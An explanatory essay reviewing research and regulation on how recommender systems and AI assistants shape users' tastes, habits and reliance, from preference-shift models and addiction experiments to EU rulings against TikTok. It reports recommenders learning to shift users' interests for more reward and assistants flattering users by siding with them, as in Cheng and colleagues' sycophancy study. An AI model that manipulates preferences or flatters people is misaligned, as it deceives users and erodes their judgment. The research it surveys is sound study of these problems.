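Kasirzadeh and Evans define user tampering in two steps. Tampering is learnable if the system can change users' interests and would get more reward by doing so. The system exploits tampering if, in at least one situation, it recommends something different from what it would have learned to recommend if recommendations had no effect on later interests. To do this, the system only needs a record of which sequences of recommendations led to more clicks. It doesn't need a concept of persuasion or even a representation of the user's interests.

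Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) found in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* that rewarding a system only for immediate results can fail to prevent it from tampering with its users. They point out that a system judged on how well it predicts clicks can improve by predicting better, by making its users easier to predict, or by driving away those who are hard to predict. A short-sighted learning method may keep the system from learning to change its users, but a change in how engineers train it can undo that protection.

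The researchers first showed this in a simple game. Cooperating lowered a learner's score by half a point in the current round and raised it by a full point in the next. A learner trained only on the current round should never cooperate, and ordinary learners almost never did. The researchers then trained many learners side by side and repeatedly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Many of these learners cooperated, because those that happened to cooperate scored well and were copied.

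The same training method made a simulated news recommender more accurate, but users' interests also drifted faster and further. This happened only once the recommender's accuracy exceeded 60%. Moving the learners between environments, so that none could benefit later from its own earlier actions, largely solved the problem in the game but didn't work well for the recommender.

Companies do something similar to this copying when they A/B test versions of a feed for several weeks and keep whichever retains more users. Each version may rank posts by predicted immediate reactions, as X's formula does. But if one version happens to make people more dependent on the feed or more predictable, the company may keep it without anyone knowing why it retained more users.

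Carroll and colleagues proposed a different remedy in *Estimating and Penalizing Preference Shift in Recommender Systems* (2021). They argue that short-sighted systems also shift preferences in unwanted ways, so designers should estimate the shifts before releasing a system and penalise it for causing bad ones. They use records of past behaviour to model how users' tastes change. The designer then defines a range of shifts considered safe and trains the recommender to stay within it.

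In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), they scored recommendations to simulated users by three sets of tastes:

| Tastes used for scoring | Without penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Those the user had after the system's influence | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Those the user started with | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Those the user would have had after random recommendations | −1.09 | 4.57 |

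The recommender without the penalty did clearly better when judged by users' reactions at the time, but its recommendations had about zero value when judged by the tastes those users started with. A company that looked only at current satisfaction (the first row) would choose the system that had changed its users most.

### Evidence from real people

The models show that a system can learn to change people's tastes if those tastes respond to recommendations in a certain way and the system is rewarded more when they do. Kasirzadeh and Evans built the polarising effect into their simulation, and Krueger and colleagues likewise made interest in a topic rise whenever the recommender put it at the top. Their results show what a learner does with such an effect, but not whether people respond this way or how strongly.

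Real people change in response to feeds, though not always in the way modellers assume. Turning on X's algorithm shifted some political opinions in Gauthier and colleagues' experiment, but Liu and colleagues' slanted video recommendations hardly changed any. Lankireddy and colleagues describe a 2014 study by Tien Nguyen and others in which the range of films recommended to users narrowed over time, although users who took the recommendations had a good experience.

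None of these studies tests whether a deployed system has learned to change its users because doing so increases its reward. The question has practical importance because, according to Kasirzadeh and Evans, Facebook and other large platforms have begun to use reinforcement learning in their recommenders. It is difficult to answer because their definition compares a system with the one that would have resulted if recommendations had no influence on users, and nobody can train that second system on real people. A platform could partly answer it by giving a random group of users less personalised recommendations for a long time and comparing how their tastes develop with how other users' tastes do.

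An experiment would have to run for a long time, because the first effects may not appear in people's opinions. Zhao, Sasahara and Chen (2026), in *Segregation Before Polarization*, simulated a social network whose members could stop following people they disagreed with and instead follow people whose posts were recommended to them. When the system recommended posts close to each member's own opinion, the network split into like-minded groups first, and opinions moved apart later but more strongly. If real networks behave like this, a short experiment could find no change in opinions and miss that the conditions for one were already in place.

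There is more direct evidence that a recommender can influence how people judge something they have just tried. In *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?* (2013), Adomavicius and colleagues reported experiments in which people saw a system's predicted rating of an item and then gave their own. Seeing the prediction moved their ratings towards it. Psychologists call this anchoring, which happens when a number people have just seen influences their own estimates.

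Anchoring also corrupts the data that the system learns from. Suppose a viewer would have given a film three stars but, after seeing the site's prediction of four, gives it three and a half. The prediction appears to be off by half a star instead of a whole one, though the system hasn't become any better at predicting the viewer's tastes. The system also stores the inflated rating as evidence for future recommendations.

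Whether anchoring changes tastes is less clear. A viewer who sees a predicted rating of four stars may enjoy the film as much as they would have otherwise, and use the prediction only to turn a vague feeling into a number. But people often have no settled opinion until someone asks for one, and then the displayed rating may help create the preference it is meant to predict.

### What a feed tells people about themselves

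People also use recommendations as evidence of what they are like. In 2018, black Netflix users noticed that the service was recommending films that seemed chosen for their race. Netflix replied that it doesn't ask for users' race. *Recommended Selves* (Brown, 2025) explains that a system looking for patterns in behaviour can sort people by race without anyone telling it to. The users had found a real pattern, but they couldn't find out what had produced it.

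Brown takes authenticity to have at least two parts, acting on desires you endorse on reflection and understanding yourself. A lawyer who chose her career to please her parents, but wishes she were a painter, lacks the first. She needs the second because she must first work out why she is unhappy. Feeds can interfere with the first part by treating every pause over a video as a wish for more like it, even if the viewer hated the video or had only stopped to listen to their spouse.

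Brown thinks recommendations can help people understand themselves. He imagines Hao, a man in his forties who has been with his wife since his early twenties and whose bisexuality has faded into the background. Hao notices that his feed contains many posts aimed at LGBTQ+ people. He infers that he behaves like a member of that community, which makes him want to explore that side of himself. Something similar happened to the BBC journalist Ellie House, who realised that she was bisexual after Netflix kept recommending series with lesbian storylines or bisexual characters and Spotify suggested a playlist described as "sapphic". Friends and relatives often notice things about us that we miss, and Brown argues that recommendations may reveal other things because they draw on a record of what we do when nobody is watching.

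The philosopher Casey Doyle objects to deferring to algorithms about what is in our own minds. Doyle gives the example of a health band that infers its wearer's mood from their tone of voice. It would be odd to tell someone you are angry on the basis of the band's reading. The band generalises from other people, whereas what you believe, want and intend is partly up to you. Brown replies that Hao and House didn't defer to the algorithm in this way, because the recommendations only prompted a question that Hao and House then answered themselves. Brown also thinks it reasonable to learn from people like oneself, as when someone deciding whether to have a child asks how similar people have found parenthood.

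This answers Doyle's objection, but Hao could still be wrong about why he sees those posts. He might live in the Castro, a San Francisco neighbourhood with a large LGBTQ+ population, and the system might be using his location. Suppose such a feed is shown to 60% of the men there who behave as he thinks he does, and to 50% of those who don't. The feed would then be almost no evidence about his behaviour. Hao already knew he was bisexual, so a mistake about the cause might not matter much to him.

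It matters more to Farah, another of Brown's imagined users. Farah grew up in a conservative Muslim family and now thinks of herself as a progressive Muslim. Her feed fills with posts aimed at conservative Muslim women because she lives in Whitechapel, a part of London with many Muslim residents. She concludes that she must still behave like a conservative Muslim woman, and she begins to see less of her relatives. She is trying to get rid of a trait she doesn't have, and she can't learn of her mistake from the feed.

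The feedback loop adds a problem that would remain even if the system ignored location. If Farah stops to read a few of these posts because they annoy her, she will probably see more of them, and the growing number will look like further confirmation. She would be treating the feed as a fair sample of her interests when it partly reflects what it showed her last week. Brown's cases are mostly imagined, so we can't use them to estimate how often people learn something true about themselves from a feed and how often they are misled. But the cases make it plausible that both happen, and the two can feel the same to the person involved.

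### When a changed taste is a harm

Discovering a favourite album through a music service changes a person's preferences, but hardly anyone would call that a harm. Schools also change tastes, and do so on purpose. Krueger and colleagues accept this and say they don't want to prevent changes that come from good arguments or evidence. They therefore distinguish a system that has no incentive to change people from one that has an incentive to keep them as they are. The second kind might keep offering children's books to a teenager.

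Most education would count as damage if we judged a change in tastes by the tastes a person started with. Judging by the tastes they ended up with would instead count thorough manipulation as a success, as it did in the first row of Carroll and colleagues' table. Their third standard, the tastes a user would have developed with random recommendations, avoids both problems. But there is no special reason to defer to it, because a good teacher's pupils also end up with tastes far from those they would have developed by reading random books.

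Another test, from Brown's account, is whether the person endorses the new desire on reflection. The cyclist may be glad that her feed got her interested in repairing brakes but sorry that it got her into the habit of arguing with strangers. The test seems right for her, but a process that changes what people want may also change what they approve of wanting, so someone who has spent a year reading angry posts may sincerely endorse being angry.

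One useful test of a desire is whether the person would still endorse it if they knew how they had acquired it. A pupil who learns that a teacher chose difficult poems to stretch the class will usually not mind. The left-wing user in Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation, if real, might well mind learning that the system had shown them right-wing articles to make them click more on left-wing ones later. Whether the company also wronged that user is a separate moral question. Users can apply the test only if they can find out why the system showed them what it did, and for most feeds they can't.

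## How reliance on feeds and assistants grows

The cyclist may be happy with the interests her feed has given her and still spend more time on it than she wants to. She may also have stopped looking for local news because she assumes it will reach her, or started asking an assistant to settle questions she used to think through herself. People call all three dependence, but one can develop without the others, and the evidence for them differs a good deal.

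### Watching more than one wants to

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) questions what platforms infer from behaviour. It gives the example of a party guest who eats nearly all the potato chips in a bowl. The guest may have loved the chips, or may be hoping that the host will move the bowl somewhere else. A platform that takes long sessions as a sign of happy users is like a host who always refills the bowl. In the paper's model, the platform wants only to please its users, so the problem doesn't come from greed.

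The model divides the user into two selves. The reflective self decides whether to open the app, and knows what a visit is worth on average. The impulsive self reacts only to the item on the screen. If that item appeals to the impulsive self, the user moves on to the next one without thinking. Otherwise the reflective self gets a chance to leave. Four quantities determine what happens:

- *v* is the average value of an item to the reflective self.
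- *W* is the value of what the user could otherwise do in the time the item takes.
- *q* is the probability, after each item, that the reflective self still wants more.
- *p* is the probability that an item appeals to the impulsive self, which Kleinberg and colleagues call its "moreishness".

The reflective self stays interested for 1 ÷ (1 − *q*) items on average and gains *v* − *W* from each. After that, the user gets nothing more from the items and loses *W* on each one, but can't leave until an item fails to appeal to the impulsive self. This takes another *p* ÷ (1 − *p*) items on average. For a whole visit,

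items watched = 1 ÷ (1 − *q*) + *p* ÷ (1 − *p*)

net value = (*v* − *W*) ÷ (1 − *q*) − *pW* ÷ (1 − *p*)

Suppose the cyclist watches videos with *v* = 1.5 and *W* = 1. With *q* = 0.9, she wants ten videos on average, which give her a net value of 10 × 0.5 = 5. The table shows what happens when the platform changes its selection.

| Selection of videos | *p* | *q* | Videos per visit | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
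| Original | 0 | 0.9 | 10 | 5 |
| Somewhat moreish | 0.5 | 0.9 | 11 | 4 |
| Very moreish | 0.8 | 0.9 | 14 | 1 |
| Interesting for longer | 0 | 0.929 | 14 | 7 |

The last two selections both raise her viewing from ten videos to fourteen, but one leaves her much worse off and the other better off. An A/B test that compared only the length of visits would find no difference between them. If the platform made its videos even more moreish, with *p* = 0.85, a visit would be worth −0.67 on average and her reflective self would stop opening the app. The platform would see engagement climb steadily and then drop to zero. Kleinberg and colleagues compare this to users who go "cold turkey", and note that people who announce they are deleting their accounts are often among the most active.

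Removing every tempting video wouldn't solve the problem either, because tempting videos are sometimes better. Suppose a video's value *v* rises by 0.4 × *p*, so that the most tempting videos are worth 1.9 instead of 1.5. The cyclist is then best off at *p* = 0.5, where she watches 11 videos for a net value of 6. As *p* rises further, she watches more, until she watches nearly 19 videos and gains nothing from them. The platform can't tell from the length of her visits when more engagement stops helping her and starts harming her.

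The prediction that a user will quit depends on her knowing what a visit is worth. If she expects to watch ten videos but always watches sixteen, she may keep opening an app that leaves her worse off. To find out how common such misjudgements are, researchers have to observe what people do when they are given a way to limit their own use.

### Paying people to stop, and letting them set limits

In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2022) used a randomised experiment to separate two things that the word "addiction" covers. Habit formation means that using an app today makes a person want to use it more later, while a self-control problem means using it more than one would have chosen in advance. A person can have either without the other, as when someone runs every morning out of habit and has no wish to stop.

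The 2020 experiment covered six platforms and about 2,000 American adults aged 18 to 64, according to a later Brookings Institution policy brief by Allcott and colleagues. To test for habit formation, the researchers paid some people to use social media less for a limited period. The reduction persisted after the payments stopped. If use were not habit-forming, people should have gone straight back to their old level.

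Researchers tested for self-control problems by letting people set limits on their own future screen time. Someone who already used their phone exactly as much as they wanted to would have had no reason to set a limit. People who could set limits used social media substantially less.

Allcott and colleagues also found that people paid little attention to habit formation and were only partly aware of their self-control problems. So the cyclist who expects to watch ten videos and watches sixteen is probably not unusual. Real users may also put up with a moreish feed for longer than the two-self model predicts.

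Allcott and colleagues then used an economic model to estimate that people would use social media 31% less if they had no self-control problems. For someone with typical self-control problems who spends 100 minutes a day on these platforms, that would be 31 minutes they would rather have spent on something else. They would still spend the other 69 minutes there with perfect self-control, though habit may account for some of that time.

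The 31% estimate is less certain than the finding that people used the limits, because it depends on the model's assumptions about what people want. One assumption is that a limit set in advance reflects what a person really prefers. But people may set limits for the person they would like to be, as they may when answering surveys. The data also come from one country in 2020, when people were at home with their phones more than usual.

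Kleinberg and colleagues treat the preferences people hold on reflection as their real ones. That seems right for someone who wakes up tired every morning and regrets the night before. But a nurse who plans to read a serious novel after her shift and watches an hour of comedy clips instead may have planned badly, because she didn't foresee how tired she would be. A limit someone sets on their own use is good evidence of unwanted use when they would set it again the next day, knowing how the evening went.

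### How much of this comes from the ranking

Personalised ranking is one of several things that keep people on an app. Autoplay starts the next video unless the viewer stops it. Notifications bring back people who had put the phone away. People may also stay on a platform even if they find the feed dull, because leaving would mean missing invitations and news about friends.

Kleinberg and colleagues treat autoplay as a separate design choice whose effect depends on what the platform is showing. In their account, autoplay does no harm when the content doesn't tempt people to watch more than they want to. If they are right, a single figure for how much autoplay adds to unwanted use would be misleading, because the effect would differ between a feed of videos that are hard to stop watching and a feed of lectures.

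Ranking increased the time people spent on Facebook and Instagram in Guess and colleagues' experiment, and it increased engagement with X in Gauthier and colleagues' experiment. Neither result shows how much of the added use was unwanted. People may spend longer on a ranked feed because it is more interesting, like the cyclist with the fourth selection in the table.

The Allcott experiment has the opposite limitation. It measured unwanted use, but payments and time limits affect use of a whole app, so we can't tell how much of the 31% came from ranking, autoplay, notifications or friends. Even comparing ranked with chronological feeds would not fully isolate the effect of personalisation, because the two also show posts from different accounts.

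A better test would give one group personalised rankings and another group a single ranking shared by everyone, keep autoplay and notifications identical, and then let both groups set limits on their use. If people with personalised rankings chose to cut a larger share of their use, that would be good evidence that personalisation itself increases unwanted use. A platform could easily run this experiment, but outsiders would struggle to.

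### Expecting the news to arrive

The cyclist may also rely on her feed to tell her when the council plans to remove a cycle lane. *Effects of the News-Finds-Me Perception in Communication* gave the name "news-finds-me perception" to the belief behind this, that you don't need to look for news because your friends and social networks will keep you well informed. In surveys that questioned the same Americans more than once, people who held this belief used traditional news sources less and knew less about politics over time. They came across more news on social media, but this didn't seem to help them learn.

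A second American survey, of 997 people, reported in *News finds me perception and democracy*, also linked the belief to lower political knowledge and less interest in politics. *Uninformed and Misinformed* used two rounds of interviews from the 2020 presidential election to trace how the belief develops. People who got news from social media became more likely to think that news would find them, particularly if they felt overwhelmed by the amount of information. Those who thought so were in turn less informed and more misinformed.

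People who feel overwhelmed by the news have good reason to let others sort it for them, but they get little warning when the sorting fails. If the council's consultation on the cycle lane closes and no post about it reaches the cyclist, she won't learn from her feed that she missed anything. She can go on believing that important news always reaches her, because she judges this by the news that did. She would find out sooner if she still read a local paper, but people who hold this belief are less likely to read one.

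All these survey results are correlational, even where the researchers describe them as effects. Surveying people twice helps establish what came first, but it doesn't rule out a common cause. A man who is losing interest in politics may stop watching the news, tell an interviewer that he'll hear about anything important, and forget who his senator is. His loss of interest would explain all three. Researchers can adjust for his interest in politics at the time of the first interview, but not fully for the fact that it was already fading.

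The survey questions also cover friends and social networks in general, so they don't isolate personalised ranking. Someone with talkative, well-read colleagues could have held the same belief before the internet.

The experiments on feeds don't show whether believing that major news will reach you is itself harmful, because they changed what people saw rather than what they believed about their feeds. Neither the chronological feed in Guess and colleagues' study nor the added news in Stray and colleagues' measurably changed what people knew. But waiting for the news may do most of its harm by leading people to give up newspapers and broadcasts, and experiments on the feed don't change that. A direct test would send a random group of people a weekly list of the major stories that never reached their feeds. If they then looked for more news and learned more than a control group, the belief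 itself would probably be causing some of the harm.

### Trusting an assistant's judgment

People increasingly ask AI assistants whether they behaved well in a quarrel. The assistant's answer is harder to check than a news story because there is no agreed answer to look up. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when the assistant takes the user's side. They first gave eleven AI models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were at fault. Readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong in every post, but the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases on average.

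They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in total. In the most realistic one, 800 people recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with an assistant over eight rounds of conversation. The assistant was OpenAI's GPT-4o with added instructions. For half the participants it was to treat their actions as reasonable and justified, and for the other half as unreasonable and unjustified. Afterwards, people rated themselves and the assistant on scales of about seven points. The 2025 preprint by Cheng and colleagues gives these differences between the two groups:

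| Rating after the conversation | Difference with the sycophantic assistant |
|---|---|
| Belief that they had been in the right | +1.03 points (25% higher) |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | −0.49 points (10% lower) |
| Likelihood of using the assistant again for similar questions | +0.61 points (13% higher) |
| Trust in the assistant's competence | +0.43 points (8% higher) |
| Trust in the assistant's morals | +0.45 points (9% higher) |

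Users don't seem to notice when an assistant is sycophantic. Participants who used the sycophantic assistant were about as likely to describe it as objective or fair as the other group were to describe theirs that way. In another of the experiments, people read a sycophantic or critical reply labelled as coming from either a person or an AI. The label made no significant difference to how far the reply swayed them. An assistant that flatters people can therefore gain their trust as an impartial adviser, and companies that train models on users' ratings have a reason to keep it flattering.

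The title's claim that sycophancy "promotes dependence" goes beyond what the experiments measured. After a single conversation, people said how likely they were to use the assistant again, and the researchers didn't track whether anyone did. The comparison may also exaggerate the appeal of sycophancy, because the other assistant was instructed to treat people's conduct as unacceptable. Part of the 13% could come from dislike of a harsh assistant, and one that considered both sides fairly might have done nearly as well as the sycophantic one.

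Cheng and colleagues also did not vary personalisation. Everyone in a group talked to an assistant with the same instructions and no record of their past. The results show that an assistant is more attractive when it agrees with the user, but not whether it is more attractive when it knows the user. An assistant that remembers a man's last five quarrels with his brother could use them to tailor its flattery, or it could point out that he has given the same account each time.

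*Tailored to you* (2026) describes a trial that varies personalisation. Participants asked a chatbot for relationship advice for 15 to 20 minutes a day on five consecutive days, and answered questions after each session. The researchers randomly assigned them to a chatbot that kept no memory between sessions, one that received summaries of all their earlier conversations, or one that received the same summary of an initial questionnaire every day. Because all three groups return each day, this design can separate the effect of personalisation from the effect of growing used to a chatbot. Comparing the two personalised groups can also show whether it matters that the chatbot receives more information about a person over time. But the researchers asked participants to return every day, so attendance would be weak evidence of whether they wanted to.

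Other recent work suggests that people can come to like an assistant more without using it more. *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support* (2026) followed people for 14 days as they used PAIR, a companion agent that offers emotional support. Their average rating of its immediate helpfulness rose from 4.94 in the first week to 5.14 in the second, but they didn't use it more often. The accounts with which they opened conversations also became about 3.4% shorter each day, or roughly a third shorter over the two weeks. They may have learned which details PAIR needed, or come to expect it to fill in the rest. These are trends over time rather than differences between randomly assigned groups, so it's hard to say what caused them.

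*Voice Agents* (2026), a survey of research on spoken assistants, argues that when an assistant keeps succeeding, people may learn to rely on it appropriately or may hand over too much. Personalisation can make the assistant easier to use while letting outdated assumptions about the user persist unnoticed. Ratings from a single session can't reveal either problem.

Even sensible people could come to rely too much on an assistant. Suppose an assistant gets 5% of answers wrong and a user checks one answer in ten. The user will catch an error about once in every 200 answers (0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005). Since errors seem so rare, the user starts checking only one answer in fifty, and now catches an error about once in every 1,000. The assistant seems five times as reliable as before, although it hasn't improved. A user who kept count of the answers they checked would avoid this mistake, but few people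 do.

Researchers could test whether personalisation causes misplaced reliance by planting errors in an assistant's answers and comparing how often new and long-standing users catch them. If long-standing users caught fewer, and the gap were wider for an assistant that remembered its users, that would be good evidence that it does. The trials described here don't show this yet, though they do show that people prefer an adviser who agrees with them.

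### What regulators and courts have decided

Regulators and courts have mostly dealt with the overuse of feeds. The main EU law is the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create, to be transparent, and to give users some control. The European Commission opened formal proceedings in 2024 against TikTok, which has 170 million users in the EU, according to Verfassungsblog's *Just One More Video…* (2026).

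On 6 February 2026, the European Commission announced a preliminary finding that TikTok's addictive design breached the Act. *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026) lists infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and the personalised recommender among the features at issue. The Commission argues that constant new content puts users into "autopilot mode", which is close to what Kleinberg and colleagues mean by the impulsive self. It also says that TikTok disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as the time minors spend on the app at night, and that users can easily dismiss its screen-time tools. It wants TikTok to introduce effective breaks, disable infinite scroll over time and adapt the recommender.

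TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless", according to Stokel-Walker's *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (2026). In July the Commission also targeted Meta, Euronews reported in *EU demands Facebook and Instagram dismantle 'addictive' design features* (2026).

On 6 November the Commission issued another preliminary finding against TikTok, this time about the For You feed. The Commission objects to "rabbit holes", in which someone who watches a few videos about sadness or weight loss gets more and more of them. *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules* (Chan, 2026) reports that regulators want TikTok to stop relying on viewing time and give more weight to what users say they want. TikTok calls these findings "fundamentally inaccurate". According to *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'*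 (Martin, 2026), officials told journalists that EU regulators had never before directly challenged a major platform's engagement-based recommender.

As of early December 2026, the Commission had made no final decision on either preliminary finding against TikTok. A preliminary finding carries more weight than an outsider's allegation because the Commission reaches it after examining a company's internal data and documents. But the company can still contest the evidence, and the Commission must confirm the breach in a final decision before it can fine the company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

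On 25 March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found against Meta and YouTube and awarded $6 million in a suit by a young woman who said she had become addicted to their platforms as a child. A New Mexico jury had returned a verdict against Meta the day before, according to Common Dreams' *'Earthquake for Big Tech'* (2026). The Los Angeles verdict held the companies liable for harming the woman's health by designing their services to be addictive, and a judge refused to overturn it in June, according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026). Both companies have appealed, as NewsRadio WFLA's *Meta And YouTube Appeal Social Media Addiction Verdict* (2026) reported in July.

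The verdict means the woman's claims are no longer only allegations, but an appeal court could still reverse it. It also concerns only one person. A jury can conclude that a design harmed her without knowing how many other users it harms, or how much of the harm came from the recommender rather than from notifications or autoplay. The Commission's February finding doesn't isolate the recommender's effect either, because it treats these features together.

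### Is it addiction or habit?

One objection to calling reliance on feeds and assistants an "addiction" is that it treats an ordinary habit as an illness. People also stay up too late reading crime novels and eat more biscuits than they meant to, and hardly anyone considers this a medical problem.

Some research supports the objection. Kleinberg and colleagues say that moreishness lacks some features of addiction, since models of addictive substances also describe how past consumption changes the body and therefore the value of later consumption. Allcott and colleagues use "addiction" to mean a combination of habit formation and poor self-control, which could also describe eating biscuits. They estimate that more than two-thirds of social media use would remain if people had no self-control problems. People who stopped using social media in experiments have not appeared less happy, and some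 have appeared happier. Giving up a severe addiction would presumably hurt more, though an average taken after a few weeks could hide a miserable first few days.

Other findings suggest that for many people this is more than a harmless routine. People limited their own access when given the means, which people don't do with a routine they are content with. They were also only partly aware of the problem, which weakens the argument that they would stop if they minded.

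The average could also hide a minority with a serious problem. Suppose a fifth of users account for half of all time spent on social media, and 62% of their time on it is unwanted. Self-control problems would then cause 31% of total use even if everyone else had perfect self-control. If the same 31% were spread evenly, nearly everyone would waste a little time. The estimate alone can't distinguish these cases, and "addiction" would be a natural description only in the first.

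A clinician diagnosing addiction would ask whether someone had lost sleep, neglected work or repeatedly tried and failed to stop. The Commission's indicators, such as use at night and how often people open the app, are relevant but ambiguous. A teenager who opens an app sixty times a day may be using it compulsively or making plans with friends. The experiments are evidence that many people have a self-control problem with social media, but they don't estimate how many are clinically addicted.

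The difference affects what would help. A limit that is easy to set and hard to dismiss may be enough for someone who watches a few too many videos. Someone who has lost a job because of their use may need treatment, and may also be the most likely to switch the limit off.

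## How users tire, resign themselves or leave

After a year of arguments about traffic, the cyclist may be tired of her feed. She could delete the app, or keep scrolling but stop trying to change what appears. She could also stop wondering whether cycle lanes work and just read whatever the feed shows her about them. Only deleting the app is sure to reduce her use of it, so a company that tracks daily users could easily miss the other two responses.

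### Clicking less to protect an opinion

A person who notices that a feed is changing their opinion can click less. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh built this choice into their model, in which each click pulls an opinion towards the recommendation. When a user ignores a recommendation, the opinion moves back towards where it started. Users enjoy what they click on but dislike drifting. If every click is equally enjoyable, the long-run value of using the feed is

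value = λ × share of recommendations clicked − (1 − λ) × final distance from the original opinion

Here λ is a number from 0 to 1 that measures how much the user cares about the content compared with keeping their opinion.

Suppose the cyclist starts out wholly against compulsory helmets, at −1, and her feed keeps showing her articles wholly in favour of them, at 1. In the paper's main simulation, each click gives a weight of 0.25 to the original opinion, 0.20 to the current one and 0.55 to the article. With those weights, she could follow one of three policies:

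- **Always click.** Her opinion settles at 0.375, so she ends up mildly in favour of compulsory helmets.
- **Decrease to zero.** She halves her clicks in each block of eight articles until she no longer clicks at all, and her opinion returns to −1.
- **Adapt.** She makes three fewer clicks per block whenever she ends a block at least 0.1 away from her original opinion. She goes from eight clicks to five and then to two, where she stays.

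| Policy | Articles clicked in the long run | Final distance | Value if λ = 0.5 | Value if λ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always click | 100% | 1.375 | −0.19 | 0.53 |
| Decrease to zero | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Adapt | 25% | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.20 |

She does better by always clicking than by giving up the feed if λ is above about 0.58, and better than by adapting if λ is above about 0.65. Always clicking therefore suits people who mainly want to be entertained, or whose feed stays close to what they already think. Cutting down suits people who care more about keeping their opinion.

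The adaptive policy does well partly because the formula uses only her final opinion. In each block, her opinion moves to 0.32 after two clicks and returns to −0.99 after six ignored articles. Its average distance over the block is about 0.43. If the formula used that average, adapting would be worth −0.09 at λ = 0.5, and she would do better to leave.

The model also assumes that users notice how far their opinions have drifted, which is hard if the change is slow. It treats the original opinion as the one worth keeping, even if that opinion is wrong, as the cyclist's is if the evidence favours compulsory helmets.

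A follow-up, *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (Mollabagher and Naghizadeh, 2025), models a user who clicks with some probability. Each time the user's opinion strays past a set limit, the user divides that probability by a fixed number and never raises it. If constant clicking would push the opinion past the limit, the probability eventually falls to zero, because a chance run of clicks always triggers another cut. The user therefore ends up leaving, although the rule was meant only to moderate use. Even then, friends who still click keep pulling the user's opinion towards the recommendation.

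Both papers rely on mathematics and simulations rather than data about real users. The interviews in *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (2025) suggest that users often leave for a while and come back. One man watched a couple of videos about OpenAI and found his feed full of AI content. He stopped using the app for a time and saw less of that content when he returned. Another participant described such breaks as a way to "let the recommendation system cool down". Others uninstalled apps or moved to platforms that personalise less.

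### When more engagement costs a platform users

Platform changes that help in the short run don't usually seem to hurt in the long run, although clickbait could gain clicks this month and lose users next year if it tires people out. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop where 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities largely agreed that short-run gains seldom turn into long-run harm. At Netflix, two-week results would have led to the same decision as two-month results in 95% of 200 experiments.

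Cunningham and colleagues found that engagement ranking as a whole keeps people coming back. Part of their evidence comes from platforms that left some users on a mostly chronological feed for months or years. On Twitter, which began doing this in 2016, those users saw about 38% fewer posts a day.

The clearest exceptions involve the quality of what people see:

| Change | Early result | Later result |
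|---|---|---|
| Facebook removed some quality signals, including one against clickbait, from some users' rankings | Views up about 0.4% after one month | Lower overall activity after two years |
| YouTube lowered the ranking of "trashy" or tabloid-style videos | Watch time down 0.5% after three weeks | Watch time recovered after three months and rose above the comparison group's |
| Facebook sent some users only the most relevant notifications | Time spent fell | Time spent above the comparison group's after a year |

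The Facebook ranking test is the only one of these in which an early gain became a loss. In the other two, the company accepted an early loss and ended up with a gain. Meta's data scientists, quoted in the blog post *Analytics at Meta* (2023), think people who were interrupted less opened Facebook more often of their own accord. The companies have published only brief accounts of these tests. The workshop participants also thought that reversals get disproportionate attention because they are interesting, so a few striking cases are weak evidence of how common reversals are.

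A short experiment can easily miss a reversal. According to Sigerson and colleagues, the effect of a ranking change on the number of daily users can take about a month to reach half its final size. If the effect builds at a steadily slowing rate, a two-week test would measure only about 28% of the final effect.

A test can also mislead when different kinds of users react differently. *Retention Induced Biases in a Recommendation System with Heterogeneous Users* (2024) shows mathematically that an experiment can find better retention even though the new algorithm will retain fewer users in the long run. Suppose 100 casual and 100 devoted users join a platform every month. Each month, 50% of casual users and 5% of devoted users leave, so the platform settles at 200 casual users and 2,000 devoted ones. A new ranking then cuts the monthly departure rate to 30% for casual users but raises it to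 6% for devoted ones. In the first month, 180 people leave instead of 200, and the test looks like a success. The platform has more users than before for seven months, but eventually settles at 2,000 instead of 2,200.

Time spent and retention can also move in opposite directions within a week. *Hesitation and Tolerance in Recommender Systems* (2024) reports two live tests of a recommender that accounted for signs of hesitation. Seven-day retention rose by 0.67% in one test and 0.36% in the other, while people spent less time on what they were shown. A week is too short to show whether the change kept people from tiring of the platform.

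### An unsuccessful plea to go to sleep

A platform that asks people to stop watching for the night can keep them watching longer. In *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) studied a campaign on one of China's largest short-video platforms, in which 28 celebrities recorded videos telling viewers it was late and time to sleep. For about a week in 2022, the platform raised the ranking scores of these videos between 1 and 5 a.m. for a random tenth of its users. The boost ended for each user once one of the videos appeared in their feed.

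Luo and colleagues compared 100,000 users from each group. In the group with the boost, 18.5% received a reminder, compared with 2.3% of the others. During the campaign, late-night use in that group was 14.75% higher and overall use 2.18% higher. Eight weeks after the campaign, late-night use was still 3.6% higher.

Luo and colleagues think the recommender had underestimated some users' interest in celebrities and learned about it from their responses to the reminders. The lasting effect supports this, as does the platform's later recommendation of more games and anime, which were popular with people who liked celebrity videos. But the experiment randomised only the boost, so it didn't directly test whether the recommender's learning caused the increase. The videos may also have worked as advertisements for celebrity content. A more direct test would show everyone the reminders but keep some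 users' responses out of the data the recommender learns from.

Luo and colleagues describe the result as a better match between people and videos. Someone who meant to go to bed might disagree, since better-matched videos are also harder to stop watching. The experiment measured how long people watched but not whether they were glad they had.

### Giving up on influencing the system

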